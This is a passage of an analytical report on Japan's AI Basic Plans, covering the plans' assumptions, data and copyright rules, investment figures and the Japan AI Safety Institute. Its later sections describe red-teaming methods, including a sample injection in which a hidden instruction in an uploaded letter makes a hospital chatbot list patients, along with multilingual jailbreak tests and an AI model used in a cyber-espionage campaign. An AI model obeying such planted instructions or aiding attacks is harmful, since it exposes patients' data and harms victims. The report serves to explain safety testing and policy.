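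The only national security risk the plan names is cyberattacks. Its list of risks omits the graver dangers in the Hiroshima code of conduct, although the plan promises to promote the Hiroshima AI Process. Every risk on the list was already present in 2025. The plan does say the government will keep track of risks that change as the technology advances, which leaves some room for later risks.

The first AI Basic Plan singles out two developments from 2025: AI agents that can "autonomously execute business operations", and physical AI, which moves robots and other devices in the real world. It calls for using both in medicine, elderly care, farming, shipbuilding, logistics and a dozen other fields, and for the state to create demand for AI robots by buying them. It also calls for using AI to speed up science, partly by automating experiments.

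One longer-term item in the plan is for the Cabinet Office to study the development of an "AI economic sphere", including AI agents that trade with one another, and to explore what form it should take. The office's September outline did not include this item. The study might cover, for example, whether a hospital is bound by a deal if its purchasing agent agrees a price for gloves with a supplier's agent overnight and nobody at either organisation sees the terms until the boxes arrive. It might also cover who pays if the hospital's agent ordered ten times too many.

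This is the boldest expectation in the plan because it involves an economy that works differently, while most of the other items involve doing existing work with better tools. It still falls far short of AGI, since an agent that buys gloves must be reliable and have authority to spend money but can be bad at everything else. The item also commits the government only to a study, with no deadline.

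The plan also assumes that people and AI will keep working side by side. It calls for schools and employers to cultivate "human capabilities" (人間力), which covers creativity, critical thinking, judgement, adaptability and communication, so that people do not come to depend on AI or be replaced by it. Like Kiuchi's division between routine and creative work, this assumes that people will keep an advantage over AI, but the plan does not argue that they will.

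### What the experts and the public said

All sixteen members of the Expert Panel attended the meeting of 4 November. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, one of them, Akiko Murakami, the head of Japan AISI, raised AGI. Murakami's short-term priorities included adoption, retraining and a safe environment. For the longer term, Murakami wanted research strength, steady investment, and a comprehensive effort that kept a future response to AGI in view. The minutes record no reply on that last point, and the finished plan does not include it.

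Hiroaki Kitano, chief technology fellow at Sony Group, didn't use the term but described more far-reaching change than anyone else present. Kitano said that as AI began to make scientific discoveries on its own, the leading countries were starting to take all the gains, and that success in this contest would decide national power. Kitano also predicted that AI would replace labour and that founders would run companies with AI and hardly any staff, and urged the government to prepare.

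Some of this reached the plan, which lists AI for science among Japan's best chances of winning. The plan also says Japan can make up for a late start because value is moving towards applications, and it leaves out the part of Kitano's case that conflicts with this. If Kitano is right, the leaders in automated research will pull further ahead, and good applications for shipyards and hospitals will not close the gap. The panel does not seem to have debated this conflict. Yuko Harayama, who heads an international AI expert centre in Tokyo, objected to the competitive framing altogether and said the aim should be for science to win.

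Harayama may have had more effect on the list of risks. Harayama asked the drafters to add dependence, emotional manipulation and effects on mental health, none of which were in the September outline. The December text includes "excessive dependence". Harayama and Arisa Ema, a University of Tokyo researcher on AI governance, also disliked the military-sounding term 反転攻勢 ("counteroffensive") for Japan's recovery in AI. Ema thought foreigners might misunderstand it. The term stayed in the Japanese plan, but the English version uses "strategic offensive" and the Cabinet Office's *Summary of "Japan's AI Basic Plan"* uses the gentler "recovery push".

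The consultation ran from 21 to 27 November and drew 603 comments, 432 of them from individuals. The Cabinet Office published 25 as representative, with replies, and none of the 25 mentions AGI or superintelligence. One person asked for rules on AI in defence, including a right for humans to make the final decision and measures to stop systems running out of control. Officials replied that they would take the comment into account in later policy. Another person asked the government to consider the welfare and rights of AI itself. Officials gave much the same reply, and added that the plan promised to leave no person behind in an AI society.

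Officials chose and edited the published comments, so these are weak evidence of what the other 578 contained. Most of the published comments concern copyright, deepfakes, education, local government and support for business. One commenter found the phrase "human capabilities" so vague that it resembled wartime propaganda. Officials promised a fuller explanation, and the final text lists the abilities they had in mind.

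The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association thought the outline leaned too heavily towards AI use and development, and called the one-week consultation deeply regrettable. Officials answered that they had to finish the plan by the end of the year. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group headed by Hiroshi Mikitani of the e-commerce company Rakuten, found too little sense of crisis in the outline. It suggested stating bluntly that Japan had lost the contest in cloud computing and would probably lose in AI too. Neither group's criticism of the outline as a whole depends on AI becoming much more powerful than it was in 2025.

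### Population, investment and wages

The Basic Plan expresses hope that AI will help with population decline, low domestic investment and stagnant wages. Its wording is weaker than that of the September outline, which said AI "solves" these long-standing problems. The December text says AI "could also serve as a means to resolve" them. The change may reflect ordinary editing, since the business association had asked officials to replace the outline's clipped phrases with full sentences and to write "may contribute" where that was what they meant. Still, officials who expected AI to transform the economy within a few years would have had little reason to weaken the claim.

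The plan does not estimate how much AI would help. In July 2026, Cabinet Office slides gave figures for the same three problems. Over thirty years, the working-age population outside Tokyo had fallen by about a fifth, or 15 million people. Business investment in Japan had stayed between 80 and 90 trillion yen a year. Real wages per person had risen about 3 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent in the United States.

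Against this, the slides show robots, self-driving vehicles and AI raising labour productivity by an average of 1.3 per cent a year and cutting working time by 17.2 per cent, the equivalent of about 12 million workers, a figure from a report by the financial group Mizuho. The two estimates are consistent over about fifteen years. Doing the same work in 17.2 per cent less time means producing about 21 per cent more per hour, and growth of 1.3 per cent a year adds up to about that much in fifteen years.

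So AI and robots together would make up for about four-fifths of the workers that the regions outside Tokyo had already lost. That would be a large gain, and it would ease the shortages that are closing bus routes and care homes, but it would not be transformative in the way the industrial revolution was. AGI would presumably free far more than a sixth of the nation's working hours, unless companies adopted it very slowly. Officials forecast cautiously, and they borrowed at least one of these figures, so the slides are a rough lower bound on what they privately expect.

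The plan's hope for higher wages depends on the same modest view of AI. Workers who produce more can ask for higher pay as long as employers still need them, which is a fair assumption in a country short of nurses and drivers. The plan aims to create "Advanced Essential Workers", who use digital tools to earn more in jobs society depends on. If AI and robots could do those jobs entirely, output might rise while wages fell. The plan calls for studies of AI both as a substitute for workers and as a complement to them, but every remedy it proposes involves training people for work.

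### A plan to rewrite every year

The revision clause is the only part of the plan where the pace of AI has a practical consequence. It sets the revision interval that the AI Promotion Act lacks. Because the technology and its use are advancing "extremely" fast, the government will review the plan as needed and revise it "in principle annually" (in the English translation). The Japanese (当面は毎年) means "every year for the time being", which is also how Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025) reported it. The Japanese wording commits the government more firmly to yearly revision for the first few years, but not beyond them. The clause was already in the September outline, so officials had settled on yearly revision from the start.

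Revising the plan every year is a reasonable substitute for predicting how AI will develop, because officials can adjust the plan as they see what happens. This suits guidelines and subsidies, which the government can change quickly, better than power supply, school curricula and the successor to the Fugaku supercomputer, which take years to deliver and so require officials to guess what conditions will be like by then. If a much more capable model appeared between revisions, the plan would not oblige the government to act before the next one.

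Work on the first revision began before the Cabinet had adopted the plan. On 19 December, when the Headquarters approved the text, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said AI was changing very fast and told the AI strategy minister to expand the plan by the following summer. She asked for regulatory reform, training, a data strategy and a public-private road map with investment targets, which the first plan lacked. Working groups of the Expert Panel met through February and March 2026.

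The Cabinet Office's April paper summarises their opinions without names. In the discussion of investment, one speaker predicted that models would not soon reach anything like AGI and that the extreme gains of the past few years would not continue at the same rate. The first plan implies this but does not say it. The speaker added that each industry would need a great deal of tailoring, however good the models became. If this forecast is right, the case for specialised Japanese AI is much stronger. In the discussion of data, someone else worried that AGI and physical AI were moving so fast that trying to digitise shop-floor know-how on top of patched-together old systems would be like wading into a swamp. The paper does not try to reconcile the two opinions.

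## What being AI-friendly means in practice: data rules, adoption and investment

Japan has made uneven progress towards becoming "the most AI-friendly country in the world". Developers in Japan have unusually wide freedom to copy other people's works, and in 2026 the Diet loosened the rules on personal data as well. But by the government's own account, Japan fell further behind other countries in AI use and private AI investment up to 2025.

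### Training on other people's works

Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, the most favorable rule for AI developers, predates the "AI-friendly" slogan. It took effect in January 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT's release. Training a model involves copying a huge number of works, which normally requires the copyright owners' permission. Article 30-4 removes that requirement when the person using a work does not aim to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it, or to let anyone else enjoy them. One of the article's examples is data analysis, which includes extracting statistical patterns from large numbers of texts, images or sounds.

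Companies can rely on the article for commercial work without paying copyright owners, notifying them or publishing a list of what they copied. Owners can't opt out just by announcing that they object, whereas in the EU they can exclude their works from commercial data mining by reserving their rights.

The rule is based on the idea that copyright protects what authors earn from people who read, watch or listen to their work. On this reasoning, a novelist loses nothing when software counts how often words in a novel occur together, because the software takes no readers away.

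The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright, explained the limits of the exemption in guidance published in March 2024. Developers lose the exemption if they also aim to reproduce what is creative in the works. For example, a studio would need an illustrator's permission to further train a general image model on two hundred of her drawings so that it produces pictures of her characters. It would not need permission to imitate only her style, because copyright does not protect style.

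The exemption also does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. The usual example is a database that its owner sells for analysis, since a developer who copies it without paying deprives the owner of a sale. The agency thought the same could be true of a website that blocks automated copying and is likely to sell its archive as such a database.

Article 30-4 covers the copying needed for training, while ordinary infringement rules still apply to what the model produces. A company that lawfully trained a model on cartoons can still be liable if the model draws a recognisable character. The guidance does not bind the courts, which may interpret the law differently.

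The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association has pressed for a change in the law. It objects that AI companies collect articles even from sites that have opted out of crawling, and that readers of an AI summary have little reason to visit the newspaper that did the reporting. In August 2025, the Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi newspapers sued the American AI search company Perplexity in Tokyo. Perplexity's service fetches current articles and answers questions from them, so the cases may settle little about using articles to train AI. An anti-piracy group for publishers and animation studios went further in its objection to OpenAI's video generator Sora 2, arguing that Japanese law generally requires permission before copyrighted works are used.

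The more basic objection is that the Diet wrote the article for software that analyses works, but developers now rely on it to build software that competes with those works. A plagiarism checker trained on ten thousand detective stories does no harm to the people who wrote them, but a model that writes passable detective stories might, even if it never repeats a sentence. In its guidance, the agency said that a general fear of losing sales to such output did not amount to unreasonable harm. That position will become harder to defend as models improve.

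Supporters of the exemption answer that nobody could negotiate licences for billions of web pages, and that a licensing rule would favour the richest foreign developers over Japanese start-ups. Their argument about cost is reasonable, but there is little sign that the exemption has drawn much development to Japan. By the end of 2023 it had been in force for five years, and Japan ranked twelfth in the world for private AI investment.

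*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) does not propose to amend Article 30-4. Instead, the government promises to promote payments to content holders, more transparency, and advice for people whose rights generative AI has infringed. It will also write guidelines on the unauthorised use of voices and consider changing unfair competition law. Rights holders would gain something from these measures, but they would be negotiating for payment with developers who can already train on their works without paying.

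### Personal data without consent

Japan's personal information law normally requires a company to get people's consent before sharing their data with another company. For a developer that wants the records of a million hospital patients, this comes close to a ban. While preparing the first AI Basic Plan, the government promised a bill to relax the consent rule for data used to produce statistics, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). The Diet passed the amendment as Act No. 56 of 2026. In July the regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, still had to write the detailed rules.

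Under the amendment, a company can share personal data without consent if the data will be used only to compile statistics or for AI development that counts as compiling statistics. A model that estimates the risk of pneumonia from X-rays would probably qualify, because the developer is looking for a pattern common to many patients, but a tool for looking up named patients would not. In a March 2025 paper on the reform, the commission proposed that both companies publish what they were doing and agree in writing to limit the data to statistical use. The recipient would not be allowed to use the data for anything else or pass it on.

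The Cabinet Office's English translation mentions only a "penalty system" for companies that break these conditions. The office's Japanese draft, written before the amendment passed, calls the penalty a *kachōkin*, or surcharge, a payment that a regulator can order without a criminal trial. Japan's competition authority already uses surcharges against cartels.

How well the surcharge deters misuse will depend on its size. In its January 2026 outline of the reform, the commission proposed a surcharge equal to the company's gain from the violation. A company that expected the commission to catch one violation in four would still profit on average, leaving aside the damage to its reputation.

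Treating training as a kind of statistics also assumes that nobody can recover information about an individual from the result. This assumption is less reliable for a large language model than for the average income of a million people, because the model can sometimes repeat names and addresses from its training data. Larger models tend to memorise more. The word "only" in the exemption does not solve this problem, because a developer can have purely statistical aims and still produce a model that reveals personal data.

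The amendment removes one of several obstacles to the government's strategy. It allows hospitals and manufacturers to share personal data but does not oblige them to. A machine-tool maker's most valuable data may contain no personal information, and the company keeps it private because competitors would want it. The second plan addresses that worry with measures against trade secrets leaking abroad. It also encourages companies to start using workplace data before they have fully organised it.

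### How many people use AI

The draft of the first plan aimed to raise the share of people in Japan using AI from 26.7 per cent to 50 per cent and eventually to 80 per cent, according to a Jiji Press report carried in Azernews' *Tokyo targets major leap in AI use* (2025). The comparable figures were 68.8 per cent for the United States and 81.2 per cent for China. The 26.7 per cent comes from a communications ministry survey for fiscal 2024 that counts anyone who has ever used a generative AI service, so one-time users count the same as daily users.

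It is unclear whether the government formally adopted the two targets. A few days after the Jiji report, Asia News Network reported that officials had turned down the panel's requests for numerical targets on public use and investment, saying it was too early. The second plan aims for a society in which almost all citizens routinely use AI, but gives no percentage or date. It is therefore safest to treat the figures of 50 and 80 per cent as a reported ambition.

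Even a target of 80 per cent adoption would be little evidence of how capable officials expect AI to become. It is slightly below the Chinese rate the government was using for comparison, so Japan could reach it with the chatbots of 2025.

In the second plan, the government admits that Japan's gaps with other growing countries in use and private investment had widened by 2025. The plan gives no figures for this, but surveys that officials had cited earlier show how the gap in use could widen even while use in Japan was rising fast. In the first year, 9 per cent of people in Japan and 46 per cent of Americans had used generative AI. A year later, the share in Japan had roughly tripled to 26.7 per cent, but the gap with the United States had grown from 37 percentage points to 42. Japan was still catching up in relative terms, because Americans went from being about five times as likely as people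 in Japan to have used generative AI to about two and a half times as likely.

In a much larger survey on workplaces, InfoCom Research, a Tokyo research institute, questioned 96,156 workers online in July 2025. The Cabinet Office presented the results to the Expert Panel on AI Strategy in October 2026. The table gives the shares reported in 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026).

| Sector | Workers reporting generative AI at their workplace |
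|---|---|
| Information and communications | 46.8% |
| Finance | 38.5% |
| Energy | 32.3% |
| Manufacturing | 30.5% |
| Public administration | 25.6% |
| Education | 20.6% |
| Construction | 17.7% |
| Logistics and transport | 12.4% |
| Health, care and welfare | 8.9% |

These percentages count workers whose employer had introduced generative AI in any form, even if only in one department, among staff who volunteered, or as a trial. A nurse who has never used AI would count if the hospital's accounts office was testing it. The survey therefore probably overstates how many people used AI in their work, although it would also miss staff who used a chatbot without telling anyone. The data predate the first plan by five months, so they provide a baseline but cannot show whether the plan worked.

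Adoption is lowest in care, transport and construction, which are short of workers and where officials most want AI to help. This is partly because generative AI in 2025 was good at documents and code, while care workers spend much of the day lifting, washing and feeding people. The Cabinet Office's papers for the October meeting also used anonymised data from February 2026 to compare how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude in Japan and worldwide. People in Japan used Claude more than the world average for computing and office work, and less for transport, catering and construction. Officials noted that the data do not measure AI adoption as a whole.

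Given this pattern, the government's hopes for saving labour depend heavily on physical AI, or on removing paperwork from mostly physical jobs. The October papers proposed a short-term plan, to be drawn up by the end of 2026, for the sectors with the worst labour shortages. They also described a six-member working group, including Yutaka Matsuo, that is to decide by March 2027 how to measure progress under the AI Basic Plan. The group will consider whether to track investment and how to find out whether AI has changed the way an organisation works, which an adoption rate can't show.

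### One trillion yen and 370 trillion yen

In the draft first plan, the government also sought about 1 trillion yen ($6.4 billion) of private investment in AI research and development, Azernews reported. That is about nine times the $0.7 billion of private AI investment that officials cited for Japan in 2023. The comparison is rough because Azernews gave no period for the 1 trillion yen. The 2023 figure also mostly counts outside funding for AI companies, so it leaves out most of what large groups such as SoftBank spend on their own projects.

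The state itself had already promised much more than that. In November 2024, the government announced over 10 trillion yen of public support for chips and AI up to fiscal 2030, which it hoped would lead to 50 trillion yen of public and private investment over ten years. One of the main recipients is Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make advanced chips in Hokkaido. The economy ministry's GENIAC programme also helps Japanese developers of foundation models pay for computing power. For fiscal 2026, the ministry budgeted about 1.2 trillion yen for chips and AI, including somewhat under 400 billion yen for domestic models, data and physical AI.

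In June 2026, the government published projections up to fiscal 2040, and these are easy to misread in English. A footnote in the translation of the second plan seems to describe 23.1 trillion, 10.5 trillion and 68.0 trillion yen as three amounts of investment in semiconductors. The Japanese footnote assigns them to separate items:

- 23.1 trillion yen for vertical AI, meaning AI built for one industry on that industry's own data
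- 10.5 trillion yen for physical AI, especially robots
- 68.0 trillion yen for the semiconductors at the core of such machines

The official table, in the Cabinet Office's *戦略17分野における「主要な製品・技術等」の官民投資ロードマップ（案） 参考資料*, confirms this reading. It also shows that each figure is a fifteen-year total of public and private money. The three figures add up to 101.6 trillion yen, an average of nearly 7 trillion a year.

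According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of 24 June, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi gave a figure of 78.5 trillion yen, which covers physical AI and semiconductors but not vertical AI. A Cabinet Office summary rounds this to 80 trillion yen.

The total for all 17 of the government's strategic fields is over 370 trillion yen, or about $2.3 trillion according to Reuters' *Japan to target $2.3 trillion public-private investment by 2040* (2026). It includes shipbuilding, drugs, fusion energy and video games, so it is not a figure for AI investment. A further 32.7 trillion yen up to fiscal 2035 is for cloud services, data centres and batteries. Much of that would support AI, but the table does not show how much.

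Officials produced the figures mainly by asking leading companies and industry bodies what they planned to invest, assuming the government's support measures went ahead. Where companies had no plans for later years, officials extended current trends. They used mechanical assumptions for the state's share, which the table does not show separately, and they expect to revise all the figures as ministries draw up their budgets. A company that hopes for a subsidy has little reason to give a low estimate. The totals are best understood as what industry might spend if the government provides the planned support.

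Some members of the two councils that discussed the projections in June also had doubts. Goshi Kataoka, an economist at PwC Consulting, thought 370 trillion yen was the minimum Japan needed but questioned whether the large sums for AI and chips were achievable. Noriko Endo of Waseda University argued that the government could not make private companies invest in the fields it had chosen and should concentrate on rules that encourage innovation. Tomoko Namba, who chairs the internet company DeNA, said visiting the American west coast every three months was no longer enough to keep up with AI and chips, and wanted fast-moving fields reviewed more often than every six months. Such frequent reviews are hard to reconcile with a fifteen-year total.

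Miku Hirano, who runs the AI company Cinnamon, objected to how the money was divided. Hirano argued that AI raises productivity only once workplaces use it, and that vertical AI could have an effect within a few years, while chips and robots would take longer. Semiconductors account for two-thirds of the 101.6 trillion yen and vertical AI for less than a quarter. This is partly because chip factories are expensive, so spending is a poor measure of priority. Hirano's point about timing is still a good one, particularly because the government's debt projections depend on AI helping to double productivity growth.

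The government's sales targets are also ambitious. Under the growth strategy it adopted on 21 July 2026, it wants annual sales of Japanese-made chips to reach 15 trillion yen by 2030 and 40 trillion by 2040, according to the Cabinet Office. It also wants over 30 per cent of the world market for AI robots by 2040, worth 20 trillion yen, and at least 5 trillion yen of the world market for vertical AI by 2030. The same document cites a forecast of about 3 trillion yen for the whole domestic market that year, so even if Japanese companies made every sale at home, they would still need about 2 trillion yen in sales abroad.

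Other Cabinet Office slides from July 2026 contain a more modest forecast, in which investment in data centres and similar AI facilities rises from 0.4 trillion yen in 2024 to 1.2 trillion in 2029, or about 25 per cent a year.

None of these sums depends on expecting AGI. The semiconductor total includes sensors and simple control chips, which car and machine makers will need even if AI stops improving. Officials also based the estimates on companies' plans, and few companies plan for machines doing most of the work. The spending would make sense as preparation for steady progress in automation, and the government also justifies it by citing the danger of depending on foreign suppliers.

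### Third place

The government also plans to declare the aim of becoming a leading AI nation after the United States and China, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026). The aim is due to appear in revisions of Japan's three main national security documents, which the government plans to complete by the end of 2026. On 25 November, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party broadly approved an outline of the documents' economic security sections. Jiji Press does not report how the government would measure the ranking.

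## The Japan AI Safety Institute since 2024

Japan AISI is the government's main body for AI safety. It writes guides on how to test AI systems, publishes testing tools and works with similar institutes abroad. Testing takes staff and money, so the institute's choice of tests is good evidence of which dangers officials take seriously. For its first two years the institute had at most about thirty people and mostly helped companies use AI with fewer accidents. In 2026 the government also gave it the much harder job of testing frontier models for threats to national security.

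### A small body inside an IT agency

The institute grew out of the international AI safety summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Japan and other governments signed a declaration there that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm, through misuse or problems of control. Britain and the United States set up safety institutes. Prime Minister Kishida called for a Japanese one in December 2023, and it opened in February 2024, according to the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft paper on strengthening the institute.

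The institute's secretariat sits within the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency that the economy ministry and the Digital Agency supervise. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, along with the IPA and four research bodies (J-AISI, 2026). A council led by the Cabinet Office handles government policy, and a steering committee under the institute's director handles projects. Akiko Murakami, a former IBM researcher, has been director from the start and is also group chief data officer at the insurer Sompo.

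Japan AISI has no statute of its own. It can't demand a model from a developer, inspect a company or delay a release, and companies are free to ignore its guides.

It also had little money at first. The Cabinet Office paper lists 380 million yen from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget, compared with £100 million (about 20 billion yen) for Britain's institute, though the British figure is start-up funding and not a yearly budget. The fiscal 2025 supplementary budget then provided 8.8 billion yen for strengthening the institute, about 23 times the earlier sum. Part of that pays other bodies, such as a national laboratory that studies the safety of robots working alongside people. For fiscal 2026, the Cabinet Office also requested money for a new project on the security of AI agents, involving the institute and its partners. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office counted 31 staff at the institute,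 including people who also held posts at the IPA or the research institute RIKEN.

J-AISI reports in its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) that limits on civil servants' pay make it harder to recruit AI specialists, who are scarce everywhere. It calls itself a "virtual organization" whose members work under different information-security rules, and says its many layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly.

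### What the guides ask companies to check

The institute's two main publications are a guide to evaluating AI safety and a guide to red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. The institute published both in September 2024 and revised them in March 2025.

The evaluation guide has ten headings. Under the first, a developer checks whether a system produces toxic output, which includes offensive language and information useful for crime or terrorism. The others are:

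- misinformation, disinformation and manipulation
- fairness and inclusion
- high-risk and unintended use
- privacy
- security
- explainability
- robustness, meaning stable performance on unexpected inputs
- data quality
- verifiability, meaning that others can check how the system works

Most of the ten headings concern bias, privacy, misinformation and reliability. The guide covers dangerous capabilities only indirectly, through harmful answers and misuse. A company following it would check whether its chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, but would not measure how much the underlying model could help a determined chemist once someone had removed the safeguards. None of the headings is about a model that deceives its developers, pursues its own goals or resists being switched off.

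The institute's definition of AI safety has a similar emphasis. It describes a human-centred state with safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency, in which the "societal risks" from using AI are reduced. Those risks can be physical, psychological or economic. A catastrophe would count as a physical risk, but the definition doesn't require anyone to look for one.

The red-teaming guide describes a procedure for systems built on large language models. Suppose a hospital wants to test a chatbot that answers patients' questions and can look up their appointments.

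1. The hospital forms a team that includes people who know how to attack AI systems and people who know medicine. They agree on a scope, a budget, a schedule, and whom to alert if they find something serious.
2. The team studies how the system fits together, including the model, the patient database and any filters, and prepares a safe environment for the test.
3. It writes risk scenarios, which describe what could go wrong. In one, the chatbot reveals another patient's appointment.
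4. It turns each risk into an attack scenario. An attacker might upload a referral letter with a hidden instruction telling the chatbot to list everyone booked for that day.
5. It carries out the attacks, trying individual prompts as well as the whole system with its filters and database connected, and records what happens.
6. It analyses which attacks worked and how much harm they could do, and reports to the people responsible.
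7. The hospital fixes the weaknesses, and the team later checks that the fixes work.

The institute tried its method on a prototype AI system and added the detailed procedures and reports to the 2025 revision. The method makes sense for a hospital that needs to know whether its chatbot leaks records. It is less useful for finding the limits of what a new model can do, because the team starts from harms it has already imagined for one product.

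In September 2025 the institute released a free testing tool, with source code and test data, to make the guides easier to apply. A month later it set up a task force with about ten companies to improve the tool. The task force's April 2026 summary (J-AISI, 2026) treats two outcomes as failures: unsafe AI, which harms users and damages its developer's reputation, and "safe but inconvenient AI", which costs too much and drives users away.

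The institute helps run the working group that is revising the list of AI risks in the government's AI Guidelines for Business. The March 2026 version of the guidelines added unintended behaviour by systems acting autonomously and the difficulty of controlling complex ones, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026). These risks are closer to loss of control than anything among the ten headings, although they also include ordinary failures, such as an office agent deleting the wrong files. A communications ministry paper acknowledged that the countermeasures were basic and had been added to older text. The working group has kept its drafts private, and the ministries plan to publish the next version of the guidelines in late March 2027.

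### Joint tests and the agreement with Anthropic

Most of the institute's published model testing has been joint work. In November 2024 the institute became a founding member of an international network of safety institutes, which now has ten members. The Cabinet Office credits Japan with leading the network's work on joint testing.

The network's second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Institutes tested two open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, in ten languages including Japanese, Korean, Farsi and Kiswahili. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Both an AI model and human reviewers graded the answers. The safeguards' strength varied by language and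 type of harm. The AI grader's reliability varied too, so an institute that relied on it alone could misjudge a model's safety in some languages.

This matters a great deal for Japan, which mostly uses foreign models in Japanese. Their developers may never notice that a model refuses a request in English but answers it in Japanese.

The third exercise, which the network reported in July 2025, was about AI agents. Singapore's institute led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led tests on cybersecurity. The participants took tasks from public benchmarks and mainly wanted to learn how to test agents properly, so the results are of little use for judging which models were dangerous. In December 2025, the network agreed to drop "safety institutes" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security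 Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes how the network met in Seoul in July 2026 as it completed its first guidance on best practice. That October, Japan's institute held its first joint technical workshop with South Korea's, with 30 participants over two days, according to 春夏冬's *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (2026).

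On 29 October 2025 the institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic. The two agreed to share information and good practice on evaluating models, to develop tools and benchmarks for measuring capabilities and risks, and to exchange views on how AI is developing. The Cabinet Office's list of the memorandum's main points doesn't include access to models before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Prime Minister Takaichi the same day. Takaichi thanked the company for working with the institute and said she hoped it would invest more in Japan, perhaps in a development centre.

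The Cabinet Office's April 2026 paper proposes going further by having the institute evaluate new products from companies that have signed such memoranda. It also lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that should join a public-private arrangement for responding to serious international incidents.

According to the same paper, the institute had not been able to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations by itself at that point. The National Institute of Informatics had made the data that the institute supplied to other countries for testing Japanese-language models. NEC and other contractors had built a tool for detecting harmful output that the institute released under its own name. The institute was not checking models for hidden backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer people's opinions. The office blamed the shortage of staff and money, and concluded that the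 institute had ended up producing only guides for companies.

That last judgement is a little unfair to the joint exercises, which did produce findings about language. But it shows that, two years after its founding, Japan AISI could not independently test frontier models, which is what Britain's institute is best known for.

### Doubling the staff

In the first AI Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office promised to "immediately expand staffing" at the institute to about twice its existing level. Its benchmark was Britain's AI Security Institute, which had about 200 people and an initial budget of about £100 million. Asia News Network put the Japanese staff at roughly 30 when it reported the draft in December 2025. Doubling that would give about 60, less than a third of the British total, so the benchmark was a long-term ambition.

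On 19 December, four days before the Cabinet adopted the plan, Takaichi went beyond it by telling the ministers for AI strategy and the economy to aim for a staff of 200, "on a par with Britain", drawn from every ministry, universities and industry. The same day, an LDP committee called for a staff of 60 as a first step, with people on loan from every ministry and salaries above the civil service scale. It also wanted the Cabinet Office to become a joint supervisor, which would require a change in the law, and to provide stable funding together with the economy ministry.

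The institute did not double its staff immediately as planned, and still had about 30 people, full-time and part-time, at the end of March 2026. By its own count, its American counterpart and the EU's AI Office had about 60 each. In mid-February, officials had asked ministries to lend staff for one or two years at a time, some starting in April and the rest by about July. They sought to fill 13 posts this way, which would bring the total to about 44 and leave about 16 people to recruit.

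The April roadmap sets targets of 60 staff for fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and 100 by fiscal 2028. Even the 2028 target is half the number the Prime Minister asked for. The second AI Basic Plan promises more technical recruits, but its passages on the institute no longer include the British benchmark or the promise to double the institute's staff.

Pay is probably the hardest constraint. Someone who can test whether a model can break into a power company's network can earn far more at the company that built the model. Britain's institute faces the same problem and has still hired well, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). But the British institute offered people early access to frontier models, and Japan has less of that access to offer.

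Japan's partner bodies can make up for some of the shortage. In October 2026 the communications research institute NICT, the AI company Preferred Networks and the cloud company Sakura Internet announced a platform that will continuously test generative AI with automatically generated risky questions, according to 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026). They hope to start running it in fiscal 2027.

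### Testing frontier AI for national security

The Cabinet Office's second AI Basic Plan gives the institute the new task of "proactive evaluation of highly capable frontier AI" to deter events that threaten national security. The institute is also to assess how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence, and to help share information in a crisis. The plan calls for a way for ministries to use the institute's results in their own rules and guidelines.

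Cyberattacks were the main reason. The April paper devotes a page to Anthropic's report of an espionage campaign in September 2025. In officials' summary, people did only 10 to 20 per cent of the work and Claude did the rest. The government had advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind when it published its draft plan in June, according to a Jiji Press report carried by Japan Herald, *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*.

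A test doesn't deter attackers by itself, but it could lead others to strengthen their defenses. For example, the institute might find that a new model can discover flaws in the software that runs Japanese railways. It would warn the national cybersecurity office, railway companies would fix the flaws, and the developer might tighten its safeguards before criminals got access. Each of these steps depends on the institute seeing the model before release, because attackers have it from release day.

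The institute's weak point is access to models. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model decides who sees it early and whether testers may switch off its safeguards. Britain's institute cannot compel developers either, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that the goodwill it relies on has come under threat. Japan has less bargaining power than Britain because it has fewer specialists and no leading developer of its own. The working group that reported in November 2026 considered whether the law should give the state a role in checking frontier models.

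The roadmap also schedules tests of whether a model can help someone make chemical and biological weapons, alongside tests for deepfakes and copyright infringement. The weapons tests would be a real change from the 2024 guides, because only a very capable model could make harm on that scale much more likely. They would still be tests of misuse by a person. Neither the roadmap nor the second plan's passages on the institute schedule tests for deception by a model or for loss of control.

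In slides on responding to AI incidents, J-AISI argues that pre-release tests depend on assumptions fixed in advance, while a system's behaviour keeps changing as it encounters real users, data and tools. It therefore wants evaluation to continue once a system is in use. The argument is good, though it also suits an institute that rarely gets to see models before release. It works best for failures that start small, because a model that can help make a biological weapon needs testing before anyone can use it.

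### What officials want the institute for

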